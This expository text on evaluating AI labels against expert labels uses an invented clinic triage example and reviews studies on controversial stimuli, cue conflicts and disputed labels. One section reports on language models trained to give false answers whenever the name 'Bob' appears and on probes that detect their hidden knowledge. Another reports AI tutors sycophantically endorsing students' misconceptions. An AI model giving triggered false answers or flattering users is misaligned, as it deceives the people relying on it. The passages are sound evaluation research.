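Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, developed this method to find out which image-recognition models see as people do. They compared nine models that read handwritten digits. Such models agree on nearly all ordinary digits, so ordinary digits barely distinguish them. The researchers therefore built *controversial stimuli*, images that two models classify differently. ("Stimulus" is the psychologists' word for whatever a participant sees or hears.)

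To measure how controversial an image is, suppose that model A should see a 7 and model B a 3. The score is

*c* = min{*p*<sub>A</sub>(7), 1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>(3), *p*<sub>B</sub>(3), 1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>(7)},

where *p*<sub>A</sub>(7) is the probability that model A gives to the image containing a 7. The score is high only if each model is confident of its own digit and also rejects the other one. If A gives 0.95 to the 7 and 0.10 to the 3, while B gives 0.85 to the 3 and 0.40 to the 7, the four terms are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60. The score is 0.60, because B has not really ruled out a 7. The researchers required at least 0.75.

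Any answer a person gives for such an image contradicts at least one of the models. An answer of 7 contradicts model B, an answer of 3 contradicts model A, and an answer of both digits or neither contradicts both models. The researchers could build the images without knowing the right answers, so they needed human judgements only at the end.

High-scoring images can come from search or synthesis. A *search* looks through an existing collection. *Synthesis* starts from an image, in this case random noise, and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the score. Synthesis can produce images that no collection contains, but it sometimes fails, for instance when both models have the same boundary between 3s and 7s.

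Thirty people judged 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits. The model that best predicted their judgements learns what each digit looks like, rather than only how to tell the digits apart. But it predicted judgements of the ordinary digits less well than several other models did. Many of the images designed to make two ordinary classifiers disagree looked like meaningless noise to people, which was evidence against both classifiers as models of human judgement.

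The method also works on text. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) reports an experiment with pairs of sentences for which two language models strongly disagreed about which sentence was more likely to occur. The researchers either picked the sentences from a collection or changed natural sentences step by step until the models disagreed. They then asked people which sentence in each pair was more likely.

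The clinic could do the same with its generator and a small classifier trained on clinicians' labels. With only two possible labels, if the generator labels a message urgent and the classifier does not, the message's score is the smaller of *p*<sub>generator</sub>(urgent) and 1 − *p*<sub>classifier</sub>(urgent). Clinicians would then label only the high-scoring messages. Searching real messages suits the clinic better than synthesizing new ones, because the clinic wants to know how its model treats messages that patients actually write.

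The second model needs to be separate from the trained model. If the clinic picked messages on which the trained model and the generator disagree, the generator-siding rate would be zero because of how the messages were chosen.

### How much built cases can add

Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, compared built cases with more conventional ones. They trained six neural networks of the same design on different tasks, such as identifying faces or recognising objects, and tested which one best predicted how different two faces look to people. Participants arranged pairs of computer-generated faces on a scale from identical to maximally different. Thirty people saw randomly chosen pairs, another thirty saw pairs spaced evenly from identical to very different, and a further thirty saw pairs optimised so that the six networks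 would make different predictions.

Only the controversial pairs singled out a best network; the random and evenly spaced pairs did not. The best network, which was trained to infer the graphics program settings used to generate each face, matched people significantly better than the other five. A second controversial set gave the same result. However, that network had an advantage because the same graphics program had produced the faces in the experiment.

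People judged the evenly spaced pairs very consistently, and every network predicted those judgements almost as well as possible. A clinic that built its cases only from the messages on which its clinicians agreed most firmly might likewise find few that the generator gets wrong.

Golan and colleagues call controversial stimuli a "magnifying glass" for differences between models, and advise against reading the scores as absolute measures of quality. The same caution applies to minimal pairs. If the trained model sides with the clinicians on 30% of the 133 built cases, the rate could differ for disagreements in the clinic's real mail. Weighting can't correct the figure, because the built cases weren't sampled from that mail with known probabilities. The clinic should report the two sets separately, using the built cases to learn which feature the model follows and the sampled cases to estimate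 how often it goes wrong.

### Lessons from cue-conflict images

The best-known test of this kind comes from computer vision, and its critics have found faults that written cases can share. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with images that combine the shape of one class of object with the texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. People tend to go by the shape, but a standard image classifier's top answer for the cat was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on images with altered textures, it learned to go by shape instead.

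These are *cue-conflict* images. Shape and texture are cues that normally point to the same answer, just as alarm and serious illness often go together in patient messages. The usual score is

shape bias = *n*<sub>shape</sub> / (*n*<sub>shape</sub> + *n*<sub>texture</sub>),

where *n*<sub>shape</sub> is the number of images on which the model names the object that supplied the shape, and *n*<sub>texture</sub> the number on which it names the object that supplied the texture. Images on which it names anything else drop out.

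Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the images themselves favoured texture. The process that transferred the texture also transferred colours and bits of outline, so "texture" was not a single cue. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it filled more of the image than the shape did. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

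Each of these faults has a counterpart in patient messages. An alarmed rewrite may add new medical claims along with the tone. It may also spend four sentences on fear and half a sentence on the calf, so that a model follows the fear because there is more of it. And if the clinicians' form includes the instruction "judge the medical risk only" but the generator's prompt does not, that difference contributes to the disagreement between their labels. The clinic can address these faults by keeping the medical sentences fixed, giving both tones about the same length and using the same instructions for both labellers.

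Burgert and colleagues also distinguish the cue that decides a model's answer when cues conflict from the cue it relies on in ordinary use. A cue may decide a conflict only because it is conspicuous. To measure reliance, they removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. A standard network kept 80% of its normal accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they shuffled small patches of the image, which destroyed local shape. People kept 76% after the same shuffling. The network therefore seems to have relied on local shape far more than on texture. The clinic can do something similar by adding a third version of each message without the greeting, thanks and pleading. If the model recognises the bare calf message as urgent, it can use the symptoms, and its error on the calm version comes from the tone.

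Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many cue-conflict images are hard to read. They asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in these images. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. If people can't recognise a cue, a model's failure to follow it isn't evidence that the model is biased toward the other cue.

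Their second objection is that the score hides how often a model names neither the right shape nor the right texture. A model that names the right shape on 8% of images and the right texture on 2% has a shape bias of 0.8, the same as a model that manages 80% and 20%, even though the first model fails on nine images in ten. Kim and colleagues report that ordinary image classifiers choosing from their full list of labels named the shape on 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture on 21%, which leaves three images in four out of the score. When only the preselected classes counted as possible answers, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias rises from 0.16 to 0.40 solely because the list of permitted answers changed.

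The clinic should therefore let its model answer as it does in use, and report how often it sides with each labeller as a share of all cases, including those where it sides with neither. If there are only two labels, a model that fails at the task and guesses will side with the clinicians half the time, as will a model that follows the symptoms in half of the conflicts and the tone in the other half. The clinic can distinguish the two by checking the messages on which the labellers agree, because the guessing model will also get half of those wrong.

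Kim and colleagues built a replacement set of 6,000 images with cues that people recognise more reliably, and scored the use of each cue separately. A standard network had a texture preference of 0.77 on the original images and 0.49 on the new set, which is essentially no preference. The new set has its own assumptions, including a choice of objects with unusually distinctive shapes or textures, so 0.49 isn't necessarily the true value. But the gap shows that a result can depend on how the cases were built. The clinic can check for this by having two people each write half the pairs independently, then comparing the siding rates on the two halves.

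### Planting a disagreement on purpose

So far, the evaluator has had to infer which rule the trained model learned. Running the test on a model that was deliberately given a known rule helps show whether the test works.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created 96 such models. They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and gave every question two labels. One was the true answer. The other came from a false but systematic rule:

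| Question | Rule behind the false label |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes, if the result equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes, if it lies east of Greenwich |
| Did this author write this book? | Yes, if the first name is right |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | The answer depends on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never" |

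They then trained eight language models on each set. The training label was the true one when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and the false one when it contained "Bob". Each model therefore learned both rules, and the name determined which it used.

The researchers wanted to know whether a model still represents the truth internally while it gives Bob's false answers. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), on prompts with Alice and then applied them to prompts with Bob. In one analysis, they scored the probes only on questions where Alice's and Bob's labels differ, for the same reason the clinic discards messages whose labels agree. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. On these questions, an AUROC of 1 means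 the probe's ranking fully matches Alice's labels, and 0 means it fully matches Bob's.

Probes on the middle layers mostly kept following Alice, even though the models' outputs followed Bob. The researchers measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe closed. The best method closed 89% on average, and 75% when the researchers trained the probe only on easy questions with Alice and tested it on hard ones with Bob. In that test, the probe's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for the untruthful baseline and 0.87 for the truthful ceiling.

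The models had trouble learning some of the planted rules, such as the false labels for book authors and capital cities, and truthful and untruthful performance was almost equal on those questions. A planted disagreement therefore needs the same confirmation as a written one before anyone uses it to judge a test.

The clinic can check its set of pairs by planting a rule in the training labels. It relabels its training messages as urgent if the patient sounds alarmed and not urgent otherwise. It then trains one copy of its model on these labels and another on clinicians' labels. On the 133 built cases, the first copy should give the generator's answer almost every time and the second the clinicians'. If the two copies get similar scores, the pairs are flawed and can't be used to judge the real model. The clinic can also apply the planted rule to only a quarter or half of the training messages,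 to see how strongly a model must follow the rule before the test detects it.

A planted rule is a poor test of how readily a model picks up a real generator's habits. Bob's rules have no exceptions, while a real generator follows tone in some messages, ignores it in others, and makes unrelated mistakes. The quirky models also learned the true answers during the same training, with a name in the prompt to signal which set to use, whereas a model trained only on generator labels gets neither the true answers nor the signal. Mallen and colleagues note that a model might always use a rule that departs from the truth only on questions nobody can check, and their experiment doesn't cover that case.

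## Checking which label is right

The clinic's siding rates so far are based on the assumption that the first clinician's label is right. But clinicians make mistakes too, and their mistakes are far more common among the disagreement cases than in the full sample.

### Why disagreements concentrate expert mistakes

Suppose the clinician is right on 95% of the 2,000 sampled messages and the generator on 90%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. The messages then fall into four groups:

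| Invented numbers | Generator right | Generator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 1,710 | 190 |
| Clinician wrong | 90 | 10 |

The two labels differ on 190 + 90 = 280 messages. The clinician is wrong on 5% of all messages but on 32% of these, because the two labels agree on most of the messages the clinician got right, and this set leaves those out.

A model that is always right would give the clinician's label on 190 of the 280 cases, an expert-siding rate of 68%. A model could exceed that rate only by repeating some of the clinician's mistakes. This problem didn't come up in the earlier comparison of the copy model with the clinician model because the clinician was assumed to be always right.

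The same calculation works for any pair of labellers. Let *a*<sub>E</sub> be the probability that the expert label is right, *a*<sub>G</sub> the probability that the generator label is right, and *q* the share of disagreement cases on which the expert is right. With two possible labels, a disagreement arises in one of two ways. Either the expert is right and the generator wrong, which has probability *a*<sub>E</sub>(1 − *a*<sub>G</sub>), or the reverse, which has probability (1 − *a*<sub>E</sub>)*a*<sub>G</sub>. Therefore

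*q* = *a*<sub>E</sub>(1 − *a*<sub>G</sub>) / [*a*<sub>E</sub>(1 − *a*<sub>G</sub>) + (1 − *a*<sub>E</sub>)*a*<sub>G</sub>].

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

*q* / (1 − *q*) = [*a*<sub>E</sub> / (1 − *a*<sub>E</sub>)] / [*a*<sub>G</sub> / (1 − *a*<sub>G</sub>)].

For each message they get wrong, the clinician gets 19 right and the generator gets 9 right, so when they disagree, the clinician is right 19 times for every 9 times the generator is. If the two are equally accurate, *q* is 50%, even if both are right 99% of the time.

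| Share of disagreements on which the expert is right | Expert 90% accurate | Expert 95% accurate | Expert 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 80% accurate | 69% | 83% | 96% |
| Generator 90% accurate | 50% | 68% | 92% |
| Generator 95% accurate | 32% | 50% | 84% |
| Generator 98% accurate | 16% | 28% | 67% |

The problem therefore gets worse as generators improve. With a generator that is 98% accurate and a clinician who is 95% accurate, the clinic would find 136 disagreements in its 2,000 messages, and the clinician would be right on only 38 of them. A developer who treated the clinician's labels as correct would count a model's correct answers as errors in the other 98 cases.

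With three or more possible labels, both labellers can be wrong and still disagree, so the expert is right on a smaller share of disagreements than the formula gives.

### What researchers found when they re-examined disputed labels

Several groups have taken cases where AI models contradicted existing human labels and asked people which label was right. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* for four datasets in which the task is to judge whether a text is consistent with a source. They had four language models label 160 cases from each dataset, using four prompts, and averaged the probabilities to get a single AI label for each case.

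Two of the researchers independently reviewed every case where the AI label differed from the dataset's, in shuffled order and without seeing either label. They then discussed the cases on which they disagreed. In one case, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic Party's nominee for president in 2016, and the text to check was "She is the nominee in 2016." The dataset's label was "inconsistent". The models gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and the reviewers also judged the text consistent.

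The four datasets contained 182 such disputes, and the reviewers found the existing label wrong in 84 of them, or 46%. That share rose to over two-thirds when the models were more than 95% confident in their answer. An evaluator who searches for cases where the generator confidently contradicts the expert will therefore tend to collect expert mistakes.

Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, reviewed a smaller set. The models had to decide whether each of 200 sentences was an argument for a minimum wage, an argument against it or not an argument. OpenAI's o3-mini disagreed with the crowd workers' original labels on 35 sentences, and GPT-4o on 31. The researchers concluded that the model was right and the crowd workers were wrong on 10 of o3-mini's 35 disagreements (28.6%) and 13 of GPT-4o's 31 (41.9%). Neither label was right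 on four of o3-mini's sentences and one of GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o did better partly because it answered "no argument" more often. Many of the sentences had been arguments in their original discussion, but a reader could not tell which side they supported without that context. The crowd workers may have filled in the missing context from their own knowledge of the debate.

Neither study provides much evidence about professional judgement, because the existing labels in the argument study came from crowd workers and the tasks need no special training. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used stronger labels in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* These came from two collections of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval, in which three expert annotators had judged each summary for claims that the article didn't support. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same summaries, and two of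 the researchers reviewed 141 cases where the two models and the existing label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the existing label, the reviewers usually agreed with the models.

| Study | Task | Disputed cases | Reviewers backed the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahum and colleagues | Dialogue replies | 55 | 34 (62%) |
| Nahum and colleagues | Fact-checking | 28 | 13 (46%) |
| Nahum and colleagues | Summaries | 63 | 27 (43%) |
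| Nahum and colleagues | Paraphrases | 36 | 10 (28%) |
| Pietroń and colleagues | Arguments, GPT-4o | 31 | 13 (42%) |
| Pietroń and colleagues | Arguments, o3-mini | 35 | 10 (29%) |
| Atasoy and colleagues | Summaries (QAGS-C), both models against the label | 21 | 15 (71%) |
| Atasoy and colleagues | Summaries (SummEval), both models against the label | 63 | 55 (87%) |

The last two rows probably overstate how often the models were right. The reviewers could see the original label and both models' answers. Each model also gave a written reason and quoted the words it objected to, while the original annotators gave only a label, so the reviewers read arguments only for the models' answers. Atasoy and colleagues also suggest that the models' explanations may have influenced the reviewers' decisions.

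The tie-break also favoured the models. If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the researchers took a majority vote over five labels: the original, the two models' and the two reviewers'. When both models opposed the original label, the models' label always won 3–2 if the reviewers were split. The effect was limited, because the reviewers agreed before any discussion on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases.

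A third problem is that the reviewers used their own definitions of an unsupported claim. They found an unsupported claim in 83% of the disputed QAGS-C cases and 73% of the disputed SummEval cases. Gemini flagged many more summaries than GPT-5 Mini, and when Gemini alone disagreed with the label, the reviewers agreed with it about three times in four. When GPT-5 Mini alone disagreed, they agreed with it in 1 case of 12 in QAGS-C and 3 of 10 in SummEval. The reviewers may have been stricter than the original annotators, in which case they overturned some labels because they applied a different standard, not because the annotators had been careless.

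The blind review is the better guide, but even there the share of overturned labels varied from 28% to 62%. So evaluators can't reuse a correction factor from another study and have to review their own cases.

### How to review the cases

The clinic reviews its 280 disagreement cases as follows:

1. Choose clinicians who didn't write the first labels, and give them the same written standard and the same information that the first clinician had.
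2. Add a random sample of messages on which the two labels agree, and shuffle everything together.
3. Hide both labels. If the task has many possible labels, show the two in random order instead, without naming their sources.
4. Have each reviewer work alone and write down a reason.
5. Let reviewers answer "neither" or "impossible to tell".
6. Settle the results before anyone looks at the trained model's answers.

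Fresh reviewers matter because someone who wrote a label may remember it and want to defend it. The shared written standard guards against the problem with the news summaries. Without it, if the first clinician used "urgent" for anything that needed an answer that day and the reviewers use it only for emergencies, the reviewers will overturn many labels that were right by the first definition.

If a task has only two labels, hiding them from the reviewer loses no useful information, because seeing "urgent" and "not urgent" in random order reveals only that there was a dispute. With the 30 labels in the maths tutoring study described earlier, showing the two candidates can help, because a reviewer may not think of the right one unprompted. A clinic that shows the candidates has to remove anything that reveals their source. A generator's label often comes with a fluent explanation and a clinician's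 seldom does, so the fair choice is to remove the explanation or ask the first clinician for one too.

The clinic can use the written reasons to tell different kinds of disagreement apart. "The operation was two weeks ago, not two years ago" suggests that someone misread the message. "I would see any new calf pain on the same day" suggests that the reviewer is applying a standard another reviewer might not share. If several reviewers write that they can't judge a message without the patient's age, the message is a poor test case whichever label it gets.

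If reviewers can't answer "neither", they have to pick the less bad label, and the clinic would record a firm verdict that they didn't reach. When reviewers choose "neither" in a task with two labels, it is usually because information is missing.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose a single reviewer is right on 95% of the disagreement cases, with errors independent of the first two labellers'. The reviewer would agree with the clinician on about 185 of the 280 messages and be right on 98% of those, but would be right on only 90% of the other 95, where they agree with the generator.

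But disputed messages tend to be harder than average. If the reviewer is right on only 80% of them, the share of correct verdicts falls to 89% for labels the reviewer upholds and 65% for labels the reviewer overturns. The drop is larger for overturned labels because the clinician was right in most of the disagreements, which gives the reviewer more chances to overturn a label wrongly. If the clinic counts a label as overturned only when two such reviewers independently reject it, 88% of the overturned labels are wrong. So each case should go to at least two reviewers, and the clinic then needs a rule for combining their votes when they disagree.

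The last step in the list prevents a subtler bias. To save money, the clinic might review only the messages on which its trained model contradicts the clinician. Every label the reviewers overturned would then raise the model's score. The review would miss the messages on which the model and the clinician made the same mistake, where a correction would lower the score.

### The bias of reviewing only the disagreements

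The review is one-sided in the same way when the clinic checks every disagreement but no agreements. If the clinician is still 95% accurate and the generator 90%, but both are wrong on 60 of the 2,000 messages instead of 10, the only disagreements are the generator's other 140 errors and the clinician's other 40, 180 in all. This many shared errors is plausible, since a clinician in a hurry may, like the generator, pass over a polite message about a swollen calf.

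Reviewers who make no mistakes will find that the generator was wrong on 140 of those 180. But the clinic assumes that the 1,820 agreed labels are right, so it counts only those 140 errors in 2,000 messages. It concludes that the generator is 93% accurate, when its true accuracy is 90%.

| Generator's accuracy (invented numbers) | 10 shared errors | 60 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the clinician, before any review | 86% | 91% |
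| After review of the disagreements only | 90.5% | 93% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The review brings the estimate much closer to the truth when there are 10 shared errors, but moves it further away when there are 60. The overstatement always equals the number of shared errors divided by the number of messages. The clinician's accuracy is overstated by the same amount, here as 98% instead of 95%.

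Medical researchers have long known about this bias because they face the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. In *discrepant analysis*, they apply a third test, the resolver, only to patients for whom the first two disagree. Researchers typically advise against this method because its estimates are biased, according to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review of methods for evaluating tests without a perfect reference.

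*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (Tai, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared a new test for 22 respiratory viruses and bacteria with an established one, and used a third test to check 86 conflicting results. An independent laboratory, which didn't know the original results, ran the third test on the same specimens. The third test matched the new one 55 times and the established one 31 times. The new test's manufacturer paid for the study.

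The researchers reported these figures but didn't use them to correct the results. A correction would have made a large difference. For rhinoviruses and enteroviruses, which cause many colds, the established test found 188 infections in the newly collected specimens, and the new test detected 172 of them, or 91.5%. If the researchers had used the third test's results for the disputed specimens, the figure would have risen to about 98%. But nobody had retested the specimens on which the first two tests agreed, 172 positive and far more negative, and some of those results may have been wrong. Tai and colleagues also point out that the third test works in much the same way as the other two and has its own limits, so it could not establish which result was correct.

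Crediting GPT-4o with the 13 sentences on which the crowd workers were wrong would raise its accuracy from 84.5% to 91%, but Pietroń and colleagues call that conclusion premature because the crowd workers and the model may have made the same mistakes on sentences that nobody reviewed. They suspect that these shared mistakes are rare, since sentences on which the two agree are likely to be easier, but they decline to base any figure on that guess. Nahum and colleagues treated the agreed labels as correct, as did Atasoy and colleagues, so the revised accuracy figures for the models in both papers may be too high.

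One conclusion does survive shared errors. Both labellers lose the same number of points for messages that both got wrong, so the difference between their accuracies depends only on the disagreements:

*a*<sub>E</sub> − *a*<sub>G</sub> = (disagreements on which the expert is right − disagreements on which the generator is right) / all cases.

In the example, the difference in accuracy comes to (140 − 40) / 2,000, or 5 points, which is correct. With 10 shared errors it is (190 − 90) / 2,000, still 5 points. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, the AI and existing labels disagreed on 55 of 160 dialogue replies. The AI label was right on 34 of the 55 and the existing label on 21, so the AI labels were about 8 points more accurate, however many errors the two shared. On paraphrases, the existing labels were 10 points more accurate. If the reviewers are reliable, then, reviewing the disagreements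 shows which labeller is more accurate and by how much, but not how accurate either one is.

The trained model may also have learned the 60 mistakes that the generator and the clinician share. The siding rates can't show this, because none of those messages is in the disagreement set. The model could get every disagreement case right and still send away patients with swollen calves.

### Reviewing a sample of the agreements

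The remedy is to send reviewers a random sample of the agreement cases too. Suppose the clinic in the example with 60 shared errors adds 200 of its 1,820 agreed messages to the review, and the reviewers find that both labels were wrong on 7 of them, or 3.5%, with a 95% interval from about 1.7% to 7.0%. At that rate, all the agreed messages together would contain about 64 shared errors, with a range from 31 to 128. The estimate of the generator's accuracy falls from the 93% that the clinic would otherwise have reported to about 90%. The range is wide, from 87% to 91%, but it excludes 93%.

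The extra messages also make the review more reliable. If every message is disputed, reviewers soon realise that someone has challenged each label, and they may start looking for reasons to call ordinary messages urgent. Mixing in agreed messages at random makes it harder to guess which ones are disputed.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, show how much an audit of agreements can uncover. They tested whether AI tutors give in to students who insist on a mistake. In each conversation, the student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student pushes back, for example by claiming that the class notes support the misconception. Two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decided whether the tutor's second reply kept to the correct explanation or was sycophantic, meaning it endorsed or blurred the misconception to please the student.

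The judges disagreed on 530 of 4,529 replies. The researchers reviewed all 530 and classed 520 as sycophantic and 10 as acceptable. They also reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases on which the judges agreed. Two were unusable because of technical faults. Both judges had passed the other 98, but the researchers classed 10 of them (10.2%) as sycophantic.

Unanimous passes made up most of the data, so a 10% error rate among them matters. The published sycophancy rate of 14.1% includes corrections only for the replies that the researchers reviewed. The judges' totals imply that about 3,900 replies passed both judges. If 10.2% of those were sycophantic, there were nearly 400 more failures, and the true rate would be about 23%. The audit covered only 98 cases, so a true rate anywhere from roughly 19% to 29% is plausible. Kasneci and Kasneci don't make this extrapolation, but they warn that disagreement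 between the judges gives only a lower bound on the uncertainty in the labels.

The two judges made some of the same mistakes. GPT-5.2 passed all of its own replies that the final labels counted as sycophantic, and 200 of Claude's 210 or so. Claude was much stricter, but it too passed the replies that the audit caught. The study compares two AI judges rather than an AI labeller with an expert, and its authors reviewed the replies themselves, so the 10.2% doesn't measure how often clinicians and generators err together. The study does show that agreement between two labellers is weak evidence that a label is right when both are lenient in the same way.

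An audit of agreements can't find every shared error. If all the clinicians in a region learned the same outdated rule, new reviewers from that region will confirm the labels based on it. Choosing some reviewers from another hospital or country would help, because they are less likely to have the same habits. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe modified versions of discrepant analysis that also send some of the agreeing cases to the resolver, but they say more research is needed to establish whether this reduces or removes the bias.

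### Reporting results under both sets of labels

Reviewed labels are better than unreviewed ones, but they come from a few people looking at a selected set of cases. The safest approach is therefore to report results under both the original and corrected labels, using the corrected ones as a sensitivity check to see whether any conclusion changes.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) did this in a comparison of two AI judges. It examined where JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns a verdict with probabilities and no explanation, could replace OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-6. From 990 test items, the researchers selected the 163 on which at least one judge disagreed with the benchmarks' labels. A team member then judged those items and 20 controls without seeing the labels or either judge's answers.

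The effect of the corrections depended on the task. One benchmark, HaluEval, asks whether the evidence supports an answer. Both judges had supposedly missed the same 26 HaluEval items, and the reviewer found that the evidence contradicted or failed to support the benchmark's label on 24 of them. On the 240 HaluEval answers in the study, the corrections reversed the order of the two judges:

| Accuracy on 240 HaluEval answers | JEV | GPT-6 |
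|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's labels | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| Corrected labels | 95.8% | 98.3% |

On JudgeBench, a set of hard problems in reasoning, maths, coding and expert knowledge, correcting the labels barely changed GPT-6's lead over JEV. It was 14.6 points under the benchmark's labels and 16.0 under the corrected ones. On the 69 items where the two judges disagreed, the reviewer agreed with GPT-6 on 57, JEV on one and neither on 11. GPT-6's large lead was therefore real, unlike JEV's small lead on HaluEval, which came from bad labels.

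These corrections have the bias described above, because the researchers reviewed items the judges appeared to get wrong and only 20 others. The researchers list this bias among the study's limitations. Presenting both sets of results lets readers see which conclusions depend on the corrections.

The clinic can do the same by calculating its model's siding rates once with the first clinician's labels and once with the reviewed ones. If the model seems to follow the generator under the first set and the clinicians under the second, the conclusion depends entirely on the reviewers, and the clinic should have more reviewers check the cases before acting on the result.

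### The clinic's result

In the invented example, the reviewers reach these verdicts on the 280 disagreement cases:

| Outcome | Cases | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld: the reviewers back the first clinician | 170 (61%) | A calm message about a swollen calf, which the clinician marked urgent and the generator did not |
| Overturned: the reviewers back the generator | 70 (25%) | A message about chest pain that the clinician marked not urgent after misreading "this morning" as "last month" |
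| Contested: the reviewers reach no agreement | 40 (14%) | A message about occasional dizziness on new tablets, with no word on how often or how badly |

These figures fit the calculation at the start of the section if 20 cases of each kind were too close to call. In that calculation, the clinician was right on 190 disagreements and wrong on 90. A model that has learned the clinicians' standard should give the first clinician's label on the 170 upheld cases and the generator's label on the 70 overturned cases, where the generator applied that standard better than the clinician did.

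## When experts disagree among themselves

The clinic's reviewers did not reach agreement on 40 of the 280 disagreement cases. It would be better for the clinic to find out why they disagree, because it can fix some of the causes but not others, than to have one more clinician decide each case. Those new labels would look as reliable as the other 240 but would depend on a single vote.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

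Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the two agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Suppose two clinicians agree on 86% of messages and each marks 20% as urgent. If they handed out those labels at random, both would say "urgent" on 4% of messages and "not urgent" on 64%. Then *p*<sub>e</sub> is 68%, and kappa is 0.18 / 0.32 = 0.56. If each marked half the messages as urgent, *p*<sub>e</sub> would be 50% and the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.72.

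Correcting for chance can change which of two datasets shows more agreement. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, physicians decide whether a chatbot's response meets a given criterion. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of these decisions, with a kappa of 0.512. In the original, physicians agreed on about 78%, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). But those physicians judged that 77% of the criteria were met, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, which gives a kappa of only about 0.37.

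Kappa also drops when researchers leave out the easy cases, so a kappa from a disagreement set will look low compared with one from a full sample.

### Why experts disagree

| Cause | Invented example | How it shows | What the clinic can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A patient mentions dizziness but not how often or how badly | Reviewers write that the answer depends on a detail, and agree once they have it | Add the detail |
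| Unclear instructions | "Urgent" could mean today or this week | Each clinician is consistent, but they use the word differently | Define the word and relabel |
| Slips | A clinician reads "two weeks" as "two years" | The clinician changes the label on a second reading | Show the message again |
| Schools of practice | Some clinicians see all new calf pain on the same day | The same people take the same side on similar messages | Report the schools separately |
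| No single right answer | Two clinicians agree on the risk but not on whether it justifies a call today | Each accepts the other's label as reasonable | Keep both labels |

Written reasons are the best guide to why experts disagree. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators label how the meanings of two sentences relate and explain each label. In a second round, the annotators judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. The researchers count a label given for an invalid reason as an error, and they call it human label variation when different labels all have valid reasons. The clinic can run the same two rounds on its 40 messages. If a clinician rejects her own label on rereading, the label was a slip. If everyone accepts the reasons on both sides, the message probably has no single right answer.

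The reasons clinicians give don't reveal every slip, so the clinic should also show them a few messages twice, some weeks apart. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypical cells gave the same diagnosis as before only 53% of the time. Experts that inconsistent would often disagree with each other even if they shared a standard.

Adding a detail to a message makes it a new case, so the clinicians, the generator and the trained model all have to answer it again. Changing the definition of "urgent" affects all 280 cases, including those the reviewers had settled. The trained model learned from labels written under the old definition, so some of its apparent mistakes would come from the change in definition. If patients often leave out the same detail, the clinic should also keep some incomplete messages in the test, or add a third label for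 "ask the patient".

### Separating ambiguity from error

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of an AI labeller's error comes from the task itself. They used four teaching datasets whose labels form a scale. Two education graduate students who had not worked on the answer key labelled 40 items from each dataset, using the same instructions as the AI models. If people make errors at rate *h* and the model at rate *m*, the method attributes a share *h* / (*h* + *m*) of the model's errors to the task and the rest to the model.

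GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, and nearly all the improvement was in errors attributed to the model. Errors attributed to the task changed by less than 1 percentage point. However, the formula keeps that figure fairly steady. If *h* is 10% and *m* falls from 30% to 20%, errors attributed to the task fall only from 7.5% to 6.7% of all items. The formula also uses only error rates, so it would give the same result if the students and the model erred on entirely different items.

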